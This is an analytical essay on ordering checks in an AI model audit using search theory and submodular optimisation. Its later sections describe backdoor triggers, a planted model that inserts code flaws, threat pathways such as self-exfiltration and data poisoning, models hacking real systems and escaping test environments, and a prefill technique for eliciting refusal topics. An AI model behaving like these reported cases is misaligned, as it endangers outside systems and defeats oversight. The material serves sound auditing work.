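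Stone's team suspected that the beacons might have failed, and gave the investigators two maps, one for working beacons and one for failed ones. Stone thinks a single joint distribution over the wreck's location and whether the beacons worked would have been better. In that distribution, the silence would have raised the probability that the beacons had failed. It would still have lowered the probability that the wreck lay in the area already covered, but by less than if the team had known the beacons worked.

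An auditor can do the same for a check. Let *b* be the chance that the method cannot reveal the problem at all, even though the problem is there, and let *v* be the chance that a single look reveals it if the method can. A first look then succeeds with probability *q* = (1 − *b*)*v*. The second look has an index of

(first-look index) × (1 − *v*), where *v* = *q*/(1 − *b*).

For C, with *q* at 0.5, this gives:

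| Chance that the method is blind (*b*) | Success per look if not blind (*v*) | Index of the second look at C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |
| 1/6 | 0.600 | 0.0200 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.0188 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0 |

The first look at A has an index of 0.0200, so A should come before the second look at C if the auditor thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the method cannot detect the problem. If that chance is one in two, a second look is worthless, because the first look would already have revealed anything the method can detect.

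A blind spot also limits *q* for a large batch of tests. If sessions are otherwise independent, adding more of them raises the detection probability toward 1 − *b* but never above it. The earlier estimate for 2,300 sessions is optimistic because it assumed that each session had the same independent chance of showing the behaviour.

The auditor can still sort the looks by the same rule, using the corrected numbers. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, allows the chance of success and the cost to differ from look to look, and requires only that the ratio of chance to cost never rises from one look at a place to the next. The blind-spot model meets this condition because the ratio falls by the same factor each time. Hall (1976) gives conditions under which a similar rule remains optimal when the detection chances are themselves uncertain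 and may be linked across looks.

How large *b* should be is a matter of judgement. Search theory usually takes it to be zero. The theory of troubleshooting broken equipment often goes to the other extreme. For example, Ottosen and Jensen (2012), in *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information*, assume that repeating a failed action will never work. Rerunning identical prompts on a model with random sampling switched off comes close to that, since the replies should be the same. New prompts on a new theme are somewhere in between. An auditor who can't put a number on *b* might reasonably run each check once before repeating any, because a method has no earlier failure counting against it the first time it is used.

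### A fixed deadline

In the example, the first five looks take 26 hours, but the audit lasts only 24. An auditor who follows the index order finishes C, B, C and A at hour 18, with a 0.55 chance of having found the problem. The check on D takes eight hours, so it doesn't fit in the six that remain.

| Plan | Looks | Hours used | Chance of finding the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the next look does not fit | C, B, C, A | 18 | 0.550 |
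| Skip D and fill the gap with later looks | C, B, C, A, C, B | 24 | 0.615 |
| Best set for 24 hours | C, B, A, D | 24 | 0.635 |

In these figures, *b* is again zero. The best plan leaves out the second look at C, which was third in the index order, to make room for D. A rule that goes down the list and takes whatever fits cannot find this plan, because the second look at C always fits when the rule reaches it.

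The auditor first has to choose which checks to run, as in the knapsack problem of the previous section, and then sort them by ratio to get the lowest average time for that set. In the example, B and C come first, in either order, followed by A and then D.

Kadane saw that the problem was closely related to one statisticians had already solved with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about hypothesis tests. The lemma shows that the way to collect as much as possible of one quantity while using only a fixed amount of another is to rank items by the ratio of the first to the second and take them from the top until the fixed amount is used up. For a search, this is exactly optimal if the searcher can run only part of the last look and its chance of success falls in proportion to its time. For example, running D for six of its eight hours would add 0.135 × 6/8 = 0.101 to the chance of success,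 bringing the total to 0.651.

When partial looks are impossible, Kadane's result still limits how well the best plan can do. The upper limit is 0.651, the figure with a partial last look, and the lower limit is 0.55, the figure for the whole looks that fit before it. The best plan here achieves 0.635, which is close to the upper limit. The limits get closer together when each look is short compared with the whole audit, so an auditor with forty half-hour checks can follow the ratio order and hardly worry about the deadline.

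Ordering checks by the ratio of their chance of success to their length can work badly when there are a few long checks. In a 24-hour audit, for example, a one-hour check with a 0.02 chance of success has a higher ratio than a 24-hour check with a 0.40 chance. Running the short check first leaves only 23 hours, so the auditor can't run the long one and has a 0.02 chance of success instead of 0.40.

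The auditor can find the best set exactly with a small table. It lists every whole number of hours from 0 to 24 and, next to each, the best chance of success found so far for that much time. Every entry starts at zero. The auditor then considers the looks one at a time. For a look of *t* hours, the auditor goes down the list from 24 to *t*, compares the present entry at each number *h* with the entry for *h* − *t* hours plus the new look's chance, and keeps the larger. After the last look, the entry at 24 is the best chance of success for the full 24 hours, and a record of the choices shows which looks are in the set. Thirty looks need at most 720 comparisons. The method also works when there are later looks at the same suspicion, because they take as long as the first look and are worth less, so a best set never needs a second look without the first.

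The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but *Elements of Scheduling* explains that the difficulty comes from instances with very large numbers. Rounding the values down to a coarser scale gives a solution within any chosen percentage of the best one, in a reasonable time. An auditor's probabilities are rough guesses anyway, so rounding them to the nearest hundredth makes no noticeable difference.

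The best set also depends heavily on *q*. With perfect checks and 12 hours, the best choice was C and A, with a 0.60 chance of success. With the imperfect checks, C and A give only 0.30. Two looks at B and two at C also take 12 hours and give 0.39, the best available. A ten-hour check that misses half the time is a poor way to spend a short audit, even on the likeliest suspicion. (A blind spot would count against this plan too, since it relies on two repeats.)

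Sometimes the auditor knows only that access may end at any moment. The previous section showed that the average time is the right objective if every stopping time within the 24 hours is equally likely. If instead there is a constant risk *k* per hour that access ends, so that the chance of still having access after *h* hours is e⁻ᵏʰ, the problem becomes one that Lawler and colleagues solve for payments that lose value over time. The auditor sorts the looks by

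(chance of success) / (eᵏᵗ − 1).

When *k* is small, this is nearly the ordinary ratio divided by *k*. A larger *k* favours short checks, because a long check is less likely to finish. At a risk of about 5% per hour, the order in the example hardly changes, but the tie between B and C breaks in favour of C, which is shorter.

### Set-up that several checks share

So far we have assumed that each check takes a fixed amount of time, regardless of which checks came before it. This is often untrue of internal checks. Before inspecting any of a model's features, the auditor may have to get the weights running on suitable machines and prepare a tool that picks out patterns in the activations. After that, each inspection may be quick.

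Suppose that six of the eight hours for D go on preparation and the other two on one-hour inspections, one for a trigger phrase, with a prior of 0.08, and one for a trigger date, with a prior of 0.07. Each inspection has a *q* of 0.9. Rating the inspections separately makes the internal work look much worse than it is, because all six hours of preparation are counted against each one. The phrase then has a ratio of 0.08 × 0.9/7 = 0.0103 and the date one of 0.0090, so both come after a third look at C, at 0.0125. But the two inspections together have a 0.135 chance of success in eight hours, a ratio of 0.0169, so they belong before the third look at C.

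Ottosen and Jensen study this problem for machines that a mechanic must partly take apart to reach some of the repairs. They call a group of actions behind the same set-up a cost cluster, and prove that a method from earlier work gives the best order. Translated to an audit, it has three steps:

1. Sort the checks that share a set-up by their own ratios, leaving out the set-up time.
2. Add them to a bundle one at a time, and after each addition divide the bundle's total chance of success by the set-up time plus the time of its checks. Stop just before this figure starts to fall.
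3. Put the bundle in the queue with that figure as its ratio. When its turn comes, do the set-up and run its checks from the highest ratio to the lowest. Any check left out of the bundle then joins the queue on its own, with no set-up left to pay for.

In the example, a second look for the trigger phrase has a chance of 0.0072 and takes one hour. Adding it would lower the bundle's ratio from 0.0169 to 0.0158, so it is left out of the bundle. Once the tool is ready, this look needs only its own hour, and its index of 0.0072 places it just ahead of a fourth look at C. With no shared set-up, a second look at D had an index of 0.0017 and would rarely have been worth running.

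In a small example with six actions and two set-ups, Ottosen and Jensen compare their bundling method with the simpler rule of adding the full set-up cost to every action that needs it. The expected cost of repair is 4.71 with bundles and 4.83 without, a saving of about 2.5%. The saving could be larger in an audit where preparation takes most of a day, or the whole bundle might no longer fit before the deadline.

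The proof holds only if the mechanic can tell whether a repair has worked without reassembling the machine. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting (2013)* reports that the problem becomes NP-hard without this condition. In an audit, the condition would fail if the auditor had to shut down the internal tools and return to the ordinary system to learn whether a finding was real, then set everything up again for the next check. Keeping a second copy of the model running would avoid this, if the developer allows it.

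Set-ups can also overlap in more complicated ways. One check may need the feature tool, another a collection of long transcripts, and a third both. Fokkink and colleagues cover all such cases in which earlier work never makes a later check take longer. They prove that at least one best order starts with whichever possible bundle has the highest ratio of probability to time. The auditor can then remove that bundle, recalculate how long the remaining checks would take now that some of the preparation is done, and look for the next bundle.

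This determines the order of the bundles but not always the order inside them, and finding the best order overall is NP-hard. Fokkink and colleagues also show that any order that keeps to the sequence of bundles has an average search time at most twice the best possible. A factor of two is a lot in a 24-hour audit, but eight checks have only 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can quickly try them all.

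## What changes when one check can reveal several problems?

Running one check can mean the next takes less time, if they share preparation. It also makes the next less useful if both can find the same problems. For example, a broad set of test conversations might reveal flattery, cheating or favouritism. If it finds nothing, a targeted test for favouritism is less likely to find any. The ratio rule for separate checks assumes that each check's chance of success doesn't depend on when it is run. This is false when checks overlap, so the rule can give a poor order.

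### Six problems and three checks

Suppose that a model has exactly one hidden problem, that it is equally likely to be any of six, and that three checks take an hour each. Each check is certain to reveal any problem on its list. (These figures are invented too.)

| Check | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|
| S1, a broad set of test conversations | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| S2, a targeted test | 1, 2, 5 |
| S3, another targeted test | 3, 4, 6 |

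The natural way to fix the ratio rule is to recalculate the ratios after every check. The auditor counts only the problems that earlier checks could not have revealed, then runs the check that adds the most probability of detection per hour. Computer scientists call this a greedy rule because each choice maximizes the immediate gain, regardless of its effect on later choices. In this example, the auditor starts with S1, which covers four problems. S2 and S3 then add one each, so the order is S1-S2-S3 and the average time to detection is (4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3)/6 = 1.5 hours.

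Leaving out the broad check gives S2-S3, with an average of (3 × 1 + 3 × 2)/6, which is also 1.5 hours.

| Order | Found by hour 1 | By hour 2 | By hour 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1-S2-S3 (greedy) | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 1.5 hours |
| S2-S3 | 3/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1.5 hours |

An auditor with one hour should run S1, but an auditor with two hours should skip it. The greedy order and S2-S3 have the same average time only because the six problems are equally likely. If problems 5 and 6 have priors of 0.20 and the others 0.15, S1 still has the highest chance of success at the start, 0.60 compared with 0.50, but the greedy order averages 1.6 hours while S2-S3 still averages 1.5. The swapping proof from the previous section fails here because the chance of success a check adds depends on which checks ran before it. S1 adds 0.60 if it runs first and only 0.30 if it runs after S2.

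An auditor who ranks the checks once and never recalculates can do worse. Suppose a fourth check, S4, repeats S1 with reworded prompts and finds the same four problems. With equal priors, ranking by the original ratios puts S4 second, where it finds nothing new, and the average rises to 1.83 hours. The greedy rule puts S4 last.

### Coverage problems

Choosing checks for a fixed number of hours is now a case of maximum coverage, the problem of picking *k* sets from a collection so that their union contains as many elements as possible. With *k* = 2 in the example, the answer is S2 and S3. A related problem, set cover, is to find the fewest sets that together contain everything. Feige describes both problems as NP-hard in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*. For set cover, the greedy rule may use up to about ln *n* times as many sets as necessary, where *n* is the number of elements,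 and Feige proved that no efficient method can guarantee a much better result.

Finding the lowest average time is a different problem, which Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2002), in *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover*, named and studied. Put the sets in some order, and let *f*ᵢ be the position of the first set that contains element *i*. Min-sum set cover asks for the order that minimises

*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ

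over all *m* elements. Dividing by *m* gives the average. With priors as weights, and *f*ᵢ as the hour at which the first check able to reveal problem *i* ends, the sum is the expected time to detection.

This problem is also NP-hard, and dividing it into parts doesn't always help. Feige and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to an audit with eight equally likely problems and one-hour checks. One broad check finds four of the problems, and each of four targeted checks finds one of those four plus one of the others. The best order runs the broad check first and takes 2.25 hours on average to find a problem. If three unrelated problems are added, each with its own one-hour check, the best order for all eleven drops the broad check, runs the four targeted ones and then the three new ones, and averages 3.45 hours. Keeping the broad check first gives 3.55. The difference is only five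 or six minutes, but it shows that two teams can each find the best order for their own half of an audit and still be unable to merge the two lists into the best order overall. If each check found a different problem, they could sort the merged list by ratio.

### Diminishing returns

The greedy rule still works fairly well because overlap can only reduce what a check adds. Write *F*(*A*) for the chance that a set of checks *A* finds the problem. *F* is submodular if, whenever *B* contains every check in *A* and perhaps more, any further check *e* satisfies

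*F*(*A* ∪ {*e*}) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* ∪ {*e*}) − *F*(*B*).

A check adds at least as much to a short list as to a longer list that contains all the same checks. In the example, S2 adds 3/6 to an empty list but 1/6 to a list that already contains S1.

Checks that can miss a problem don't upset this. If check *j* reveals problem *i* with probability *q*ᵢⱼ, and misses are independent, then

*F*(*A*) = the sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ × (1 − the product over *j* in *A* of (1 − *q*ᵢⱼ)),

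and every extra check still shrinks what remains for the others. Shared blind spots fit too. Whichever methods turn out to be blind, *F* has diminishing returns, and a weighted average of such functions has them as well.

### How far the greedy order can fall short

The first case is an audit with a deadline, where all checks take equal time and there is time for *k* of them. Let *M* be the chance of success with the best *k* checks, and *F* the chance with the checks the greedy rule has picked so far. Adding all *k* of the best checks to the greedy list would raise its chance to at least *M*, so together they add at least *M* − *F*. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would add at least (*M* − *F*)/*k* by itself, and the greedy rule picks a check at least that good. Each step therefore reduces the shortfall, *M* − *F*, to at most 1 − 1/*k* of its previous value. After *k*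 steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ × *M*, which is less than *M*/e, so the greedy list has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible chance of success.

Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978. According to *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010), Feige later showed that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose answers are quick to verify is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists expect to be true. For *k* = 2, the greedy rule is guaranteed at least 75% of the best possible result, and in the example it gets 5/6, or about 83%.

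An auditor can often get a tighter bound for the case at hand. Golovin and Krause describe one that adds the *k* largest gains still available from single checks to the chance of success of any chosen list. No list of *k* checks can have a chance of success that exceeds this total. After S1 and S2, the only remaining gain is 1/6 from S3, so the best pair's chance of success is at most 1/6 higher than this pair's, and in this case it is exactly 1/6 higher.

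The guarantee is weaker when checks take different amounts of time. By the same argument, when a greedy check ends at hour *h*, the audit has at least 1 − e^(−*h*/*d*) of the best chance achievable in *d* hours. This guarantees little if the next check doesn't fit in the time left. In the earlier case of a one-hour check that leaves no room for a 24-hour one, *h* is 1 and *d* is 24, so the audit is guaranteed only about 4% of the best chance. The table method for finding the best set no longer works when one check can reveal several problems, because it needs each check to have a value that doesn't depend on the rest of the set.

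Feige and colleagues proved that the greedy order's average time is at most four times that of the best order. The result was already implicit in 1998 work on graph colouring, but their proof is simpler. It treats the average time as the area under the "not yet found" curve.

1. Let *R* be the chance that the problem is still unfound when a greedy check starts, *g* the chance that this check finds it, and *t* the check's duration. The curve stays at height *R* for *t* hours, which adds *Rt* to the area.
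2. Replace that piece with a block of the same area, with height *g* and length *Rt*/*g*. Start the block at hour zero and place it between heights *R* − *g* and *R*. The blocks for all the checks then stack up without gaps.
3. Halve every height and every length, which leaves a quarter of the area. The top right corner of the block is now at height *R*/2 and hour *Rt*/(2*g*).
4. The greedy rule chose the check with the highest gain per hour, so no order can reduce the remaining *R* faster than *g*/*t* per hour. By hour *Rt*/(2*g*), even the best order has removed at most half of it, and its curve is still at *R*/2 or above.

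All the shrunken blocks therefore fit under the best order's curve. A quarter of the greedy average is no more than the best average.

Feige and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a factor below four unless P = NP. This limit applies to the worst case, and the worst cases are strange. One small example from the family they use has 85 equally likely problems. Four checks find 36, 36, 9 and 4 of them without overlap, and eight other checks split the same problems into groups of 36, 18, 9, 6, 4, 4, 4 and 4. At each of the first five steps, the best remaining check from each set finds the same number of new problems. If the greedy rule picks from the eight at every tie, the three left in that set each find more new problems than any of the four, so it runs all eight. It then needs an average of 2.67 hours to find a problem, 50% longer than the 1.78 hours needed with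 the four checks. Within this family, the greedy order takes twice as long as the best order with about 50 checks, and three times as long with almost 20,000.

In more ordinary cases, the greedy order is often good but can be improved. Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Witter (2022), in *A Local Search Algorithm for the Min-Sum Submodular Cover Problem*, compared it with a local search that starts from some order, tries moving each item to every other position, keeps the best move and repeats. They generated 100 random cases of each of two problems, with 30 items of varying duration, and for each case ran the greedy rule once and the local search from five starting orders. The greedy order was the best of the six in roughly half the cases, while local search found the best in nearly all of them. Nobody knows how far those best orders were from the true optimum. Still, an auditor who starts a local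 search from the greedy order can't end up with a worse one, because the search accepts only improvements. In the example with unequal priors, moving S1 to the end cuts the average from 1.6 hours to 1.5.

### One order for both aims

The proofs for the deadline and for the average both use the fact that, at any moment, no set of checks lasting *H* hours can add more than *H* times the greedy check's gain per hour. The greedy rule also doesn't depend on when the audit will end, so a single greedy order keeps the 63% guarantee for every number of equal-length checks, as well as the factor of four on the average.

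Streeter and Golovin (2008), in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, used this to divide time among activities when jobs arrive one by one and the scheduler has to learn which activities complete them. Their method is near-optimal for the share of jobs completed by a fixed deadline and for the average time per job. They tested it on programs from a 2007 competition for solving logic problems. Hellerstein and colleagues credit them with the first proof of the factor of four for any measure with diminishing returns, even when items take different amounts of time.

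This is useful to an auditor who doesn't know how long access will last, because the optimal orders for different deadlines can conflict, as S1 and S2-S3 do. The greedy order is a compromise between them. An auditor who knows the deadline and has only a few checks should instead use a computer to try every combination.

### When results change the next check

Until now, each check has either found the problem or found nothing, so the auditor could set the whole order in advance. An adaptive audit has an advantage over a fixed order when a check can produce a clue.

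Suppose the auditor knows that a model starts misbehaving when the date in its input reaches a certain week, but not which of 64 weeks it is. Each test supplies a date and shows whether the model misbehaves on it. By always testing the middle of the remaining range, the auditor finds the week in six tests. If the order is fixed in advance, Golovin and Krause's analysis of this kind of search implies that the auditor has at most an even chance of having identified the week after a quarter of the 63 possible tests.

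Golovin and Krause extended the greedy guarantees to such audits under a condition they call adaptive submodularity. Let *ψ* stand for the results so far and Δ(*e* | *ψ*) for the expected gain from check *e* given those results. The condition is that

Δ(*e* | *ψ*) ≥ Δ(*e* | *ψ*′)

whenever *ψ*′ contains all the results in *ψ* and possibly more. Further results, whatever they are, must never raise the expected gain from a check that the auditor has not yet run. If this holds, and no check has a negative expected gain, then always running the check with the highest current gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e of what the best adaptive plan achieves with the same number of equal-cost checks. It also stays within the factor of four for the average-time objective.

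Adaptive submodularity fails when the goal is simply to find the one problem that exists, because ruling out one suspicion can raise the expected gain from checking another. In the audit with the ten-hour coding check, suspicion A started with a prior of 0.40. If a perfect check on C finds nothing, the probability of A rises to 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. This failure does no harm as long as checks return only "found" or "nothing", because the plan is then a fixed order and the ordinary guarantees apply. Adaptive submodularity does hold if problems occur independently of one another, each check's misses are also independent, and the auditor counts the problems found.

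Golovin and Krause, who introduced the condition, originally claimed that it held for a marketing problem in which a company gives a product to a few people, sees whom they persuade directly, and then picks the next recipient. They later retracted the claim. The condition fails there because seeing that one person has failed to persuade a friend makes it more worthwhile to give the friend the product.

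An auditor who wants to use clues can instead measure progress by the total prior of the suspicions that results have ruled out. Golovin and Krause show that this measure, with a small adjustment for unequal priors, satisfies the condition. When each check has two possible results, the greedy rule then picks the check that splits the remaining probability most evenly, which in the date example means halving the range. The proof assumes that results are never wrong, so a check with a *q* below 1 needs a more complicated measure.

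Golovin and Krause also bounded the average time needed to continue until the goal is certain, for example until only one suspicion is left. Their original bound was a logarithmic factor times the best possible average, but Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017. The corrected bound uses the square of that factor, (ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) + 1)², where *p*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest prior, and needs stronger conditions. The correction left open whether the original bound is true. For 64 equally likely weeks, the guarantee weakens from about 5 to about 27 times the best possible number of tests, although halving the range is optimal there. Older proofs by other routes still give a logarithmic factor for this kind of search. The correction does not affect the 63% and factor-of-four results.

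An auditor may also have records of earlier audits that show which results tended to occur together. *Scenario Submodular Cover* (Grammel, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2016) treats such records as a weighted list of scenarios and notes that adaptive submodularity generally fails for them. The paper restores it by including the scenarios' weights in the measure of progress. It then uses Golovin and Krause's original result to derive a logarithmic bound for the greedy rule, so the bound probably has the same flaw.

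### Clues that only work together

Changing the measure used to rank checks doesn't help when two checks are useless separately but decisive together. Suppose a backdoor responds to one of 16 equally likely phrases, and testing each phrase takes an hour. Two checks of the system's internals also take an hour each. One gives the number of the internal feature that triggers the bad behaviour, and the other lists which phrase activates each numbered feature. Neither result alone narrows down the phrases, but together they identify the right one.

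The greedy rule never runs either internal check, because each has an immediate gain of zero and testing a phrase has a 1/16 chance of success. It tests the phrases one by one, which takes 8.5 hours on average. Running both internal checks and then testing the right phrase takes three hours. With 100 phrases, the greedy rule takes 50.5 hours on average and the other approach still takes three, so no fixed factor limits how much slower the greedy rule can be.

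Golovin and Krause prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method for the general problem can come close to the performance possible with unlimited computing power. Their example is an imaginary treasure hunt with many maps, only one of them genuine, and a puzzle whose solution identifies it. Reading a small part of a map reveals nothing about where the treasure is. A searcher with unlimited computing power solves the puzzle, reads the right map and goes straight to the treasure. The puzzle is designed to be very hard to solve, though, and an auditor usually has some idea of which clues belong together.

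If so, the auditor can treat the combination as one check, as with checks that share a set-up. Together, the two internal checks and the final test are certain to find the backdoor in three hours. That is a ratio of 0.33 per hour, compared with 0.06 for a single phrase, so the bundle goes first. Doing this for every combination is impractical, since 20 checks have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The auditor should bundle checks only when someone can say beforehand what their results would show together.

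In a more regular case, an auditor reports a problem only after, say, two different checks have pointed to it. Bhangale and Zhang (2026), in *A 4.509-Approximation Algorithm for Generalized Min Sum Set Cover*, study orders in which each problem counts as found only after a given number of its checks have run. The first sign of a problem again brings no immediate gain, so they don't use the greedy rule. They solve a relaxed version of the problem, in which the schedule can contain fractions of a check, and then use random rounding to turn the solution into a real order. The average time to find a problem is at most 4.509 times the best possible, down from 4.642 in earlier work, and the lower limit of four still applies.

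## Where do the probabilities come from, and what does a wrong guess cost?

Every ordering rule so far takes the priors as given. Unlike aircraft or pumps, AI models have no long record of comparable failures, so the auditor has to estimate the priors from whatever people knew about the model before the audit. Each kind of evidence has its own bias. An order of checks can still work well when the estimates are quite far off, though some errors will make it worse.

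### Evidence from before the audit

The usual starting point is a threat model, a written list of the ways a system could cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists six such pathways. The model could deliberately do poor safety research across many tasks, or undermine a few well-chosen projects. It could plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison their training data. It could copy itself out of the company, or set up an unauthorised copy inside it. For each pathway, Anthropic considers whether the model would attempt it and whether the attempt would succeed, then grades each reason for reassurance as weak or moderate. It grades the model's likely lack of inclination as moderate reassurance for the first five pathways but weak for the sixth, because the model was already known for working around obstacles and might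 set up an internal copy just to avoid a permissions limit.

An auditor can get a rough ranking from grades like these, but not probabilities. The list also favours severe harms over likely ones and leaves out honest mistakes. This can affect which incidents people see. The company's automated monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a second filter, which selects what human researchers see, dropped them. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter prioritises the high-risk pathways.

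Experience with earlier models is another source of probabilities. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists it first under "prior expectations", and the April update explains why. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models were probably not good enough at concealment to hide harmful goals through months of heavy use. No such goals appeared, so similar training probably doesn't produce them. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the gain in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases.

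The caution was justified, because behaviour doesn't always carry over from one model to the next. In September, Anthropic measured how readily its models argue themselves into a convenient conclusion, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. An auditor who based the prior for this problem on the previous Mythos model would have set it too low for Mythos 5 and too high for Mythos 5.1.

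A clean record is also evidence only against problems that earlier audits could have found. Anthropic considers its audits better evidence about misalignment that runs through most of a model's behaviour than about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It has tested its auditing four times on models with deliberately planted problems. In the most recent test, the model put flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit missed the problem. In the running example, a clean history should therefore lower the prior for cheating on long tasks (A) more than it lowers the prior for a trigger (D).

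Recent incidents are the most vivid evidence. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents. That search had missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

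The incidents also changed what Anthropic tests before a release. It built a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. It also tried ordinary coding tasks, and Mythos 5 tried to break out of its test environment in 59% of runs. The second result is more useful for setting priors, because it shows that the problem was not confined to hacking. (The first rate is probably too high for ordinary use, since the automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour.)

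An auditor can easily overreact to an incident like this by setting the prior for similar cases too high because the incident is memorable, even though the developer has since searched for more cases and worked on the cause. A scan for signs of internet access will also miss problems that don't require it.

Changes in training can point to a problem before anyone has seen it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs and staff found that version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual recklessness. An auditor with a list of training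 changes would have had more reason to look for reckless persistence than one with only the test scores.

But it is hard to predict what a change will do, and the people who made it usually had a good reason and may play down its side effects. A comparison with the last version also misses faults that both versions share. During Mythos Preview's training, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of episodes, which could have taught the model to control what it writes there. Anthropic doesn't know how much effect this had. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so a list of changes since that model would not have included it.

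Reports from pilot users cover real work, which exposed the early Mythos Preview incidents that the one-day review had missed. Real use also avoids the worry that the model behaves well because it recognises a test. But Anthropic notes that pilot use may be less varied and less adversarial than testing, and pilot users can report only what they notice. A pilot would not have caught the planted model with the memory file either, because the company's staff did not use models in the way that set off its behaviour. Reports can also go out of date quickly. After the pilot, the company added training against the behaviour it had seen, so an auditor of the final version had to judge how well that training had worked.

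### Turning opinions into numbers

Suppose the people who know the model can agree only on a ranking, with A the most likely, then B, C and D. One way to turn this into numbers is to take every set of probabilities that adds up to 1 and fits the ranking, treat all of them as equally plausible, and average them. With *n* suspicions, the one in position *i* gets

(1/*n*) × (1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n*).

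For four suspicions, this gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. Dividing each by the duration of its check (10, 4, 2 and 8 hours) gives 0.052 for A, 0.068 for B, 0.073 for C and 0.008 for D. The order is C-B-A-D, the same as with the more detailed priors in the original table.

The ranking leaves open whether B should come before C and whether D should come before A. B should come first if it is more than twice as likely as C, and D should come first if it is more than 0.8 times as likely as A. An auditor can ask the experts directly whether each condition holds, which is easier for them than estimating four probabilities from scratch.

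If several experts do give probabilities, the simplest way to combine them is to average. The priors in the running example could have come from three reviewers with these (invented) opinions:

| | A | B | C | D | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | C-B-A-D |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | C-B-A-D |
| Reviewer 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | C-B-D-A |
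| Average | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | C-B-A-D |

Reviewer 3 thinks D is seven times as likely as the other two reviewers do, but all three would spend the first six hours the same way. They can therefore start the audit and argue about D while C and B are running.

Averaging works here because the expected time to detection is a weighted sum of the priors. The best order for the averaged priors therefore also gives the lowest average of the three reviewers' expected times. Averaging assumes that the reviewers deserve equal weight. If reviewers 1 and 2 agree only because they read the same incident report, they are closer to one opinion than two. Counting them as one raises D to 0.20 and lowers A to about 0.34, which still leaves A ahead.

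The main alternative to averaging is to multiply the three reviewers' probabilities for each suspicion, take the cube root, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives D a probability of about 0.11. But if one reviewer gives D a probability of zero, the combined figure is also zero, whatever the other two think. With a plain average, no single reviewer can rule out a suspicion, so averaging is safer for an audit.

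### Problems nobody has named

The reviewers may also all be missing something. Anthropic admits that before the summer's incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It also admits that other gaps probably remain. By August its list of pathways had grown from six to eight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month has a separate claim headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", but that claim covers only catastrophic harm, and an auditor usually looks for less severe problems too.

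The auditor can reserve a share of the probability, *u*, for problems that aren't on the list, and multiply the prior of each listed problem by 1 − *u*. Comparing old lists with the problems found later helps in choosing *u*. If 3 of the last 20 confirmed problems weren't on any list, 0.15 is a reasonable starting point, though it is probably too low because it leaves out problems that nobody has found yet.

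Reserving the share doesn't change the order by itself. With *u* at 0.15, the priors become 0.34, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.13. All the ratios fall by 15%, so C-B-A-D is still best. The share matters only if the auditor adds a check that could find an unnamed problem.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind, a program that tries to list every topic a model refuses to discuss. The program starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and writes the opening of the model's answer, as if the model had already begun a list of forbidden topics. The model tends to continue the list. The program keeps the first ten items, removes duplicates, and tests each new item by having the model write six requests about it and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half of the requests, the program adds the item to its own list and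 uses it as a starting point for a later round.

They first tried it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published training data covers 36 topics to refuse. The program found 30 of them according to the paper's category table (the abstract gives 31), while just asking the model found 28. Asking took fewer prompts, so this result alone would hardly justify using the program.

The results on other models are more impressive. The crawling program found topics that DeepSeek-R1-70B avoids because they are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, while asking the model directly did not reveal them. Perplexity had retrained that model to remove the censorship and reported that it showed none on a fixed benchmark. Rager and colleagues agree that the retrained model resists censorship, but they found many of the old refusals in a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision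 to save memory. Few auditors would have thought to list the return of censorship after compression as a suspicion.

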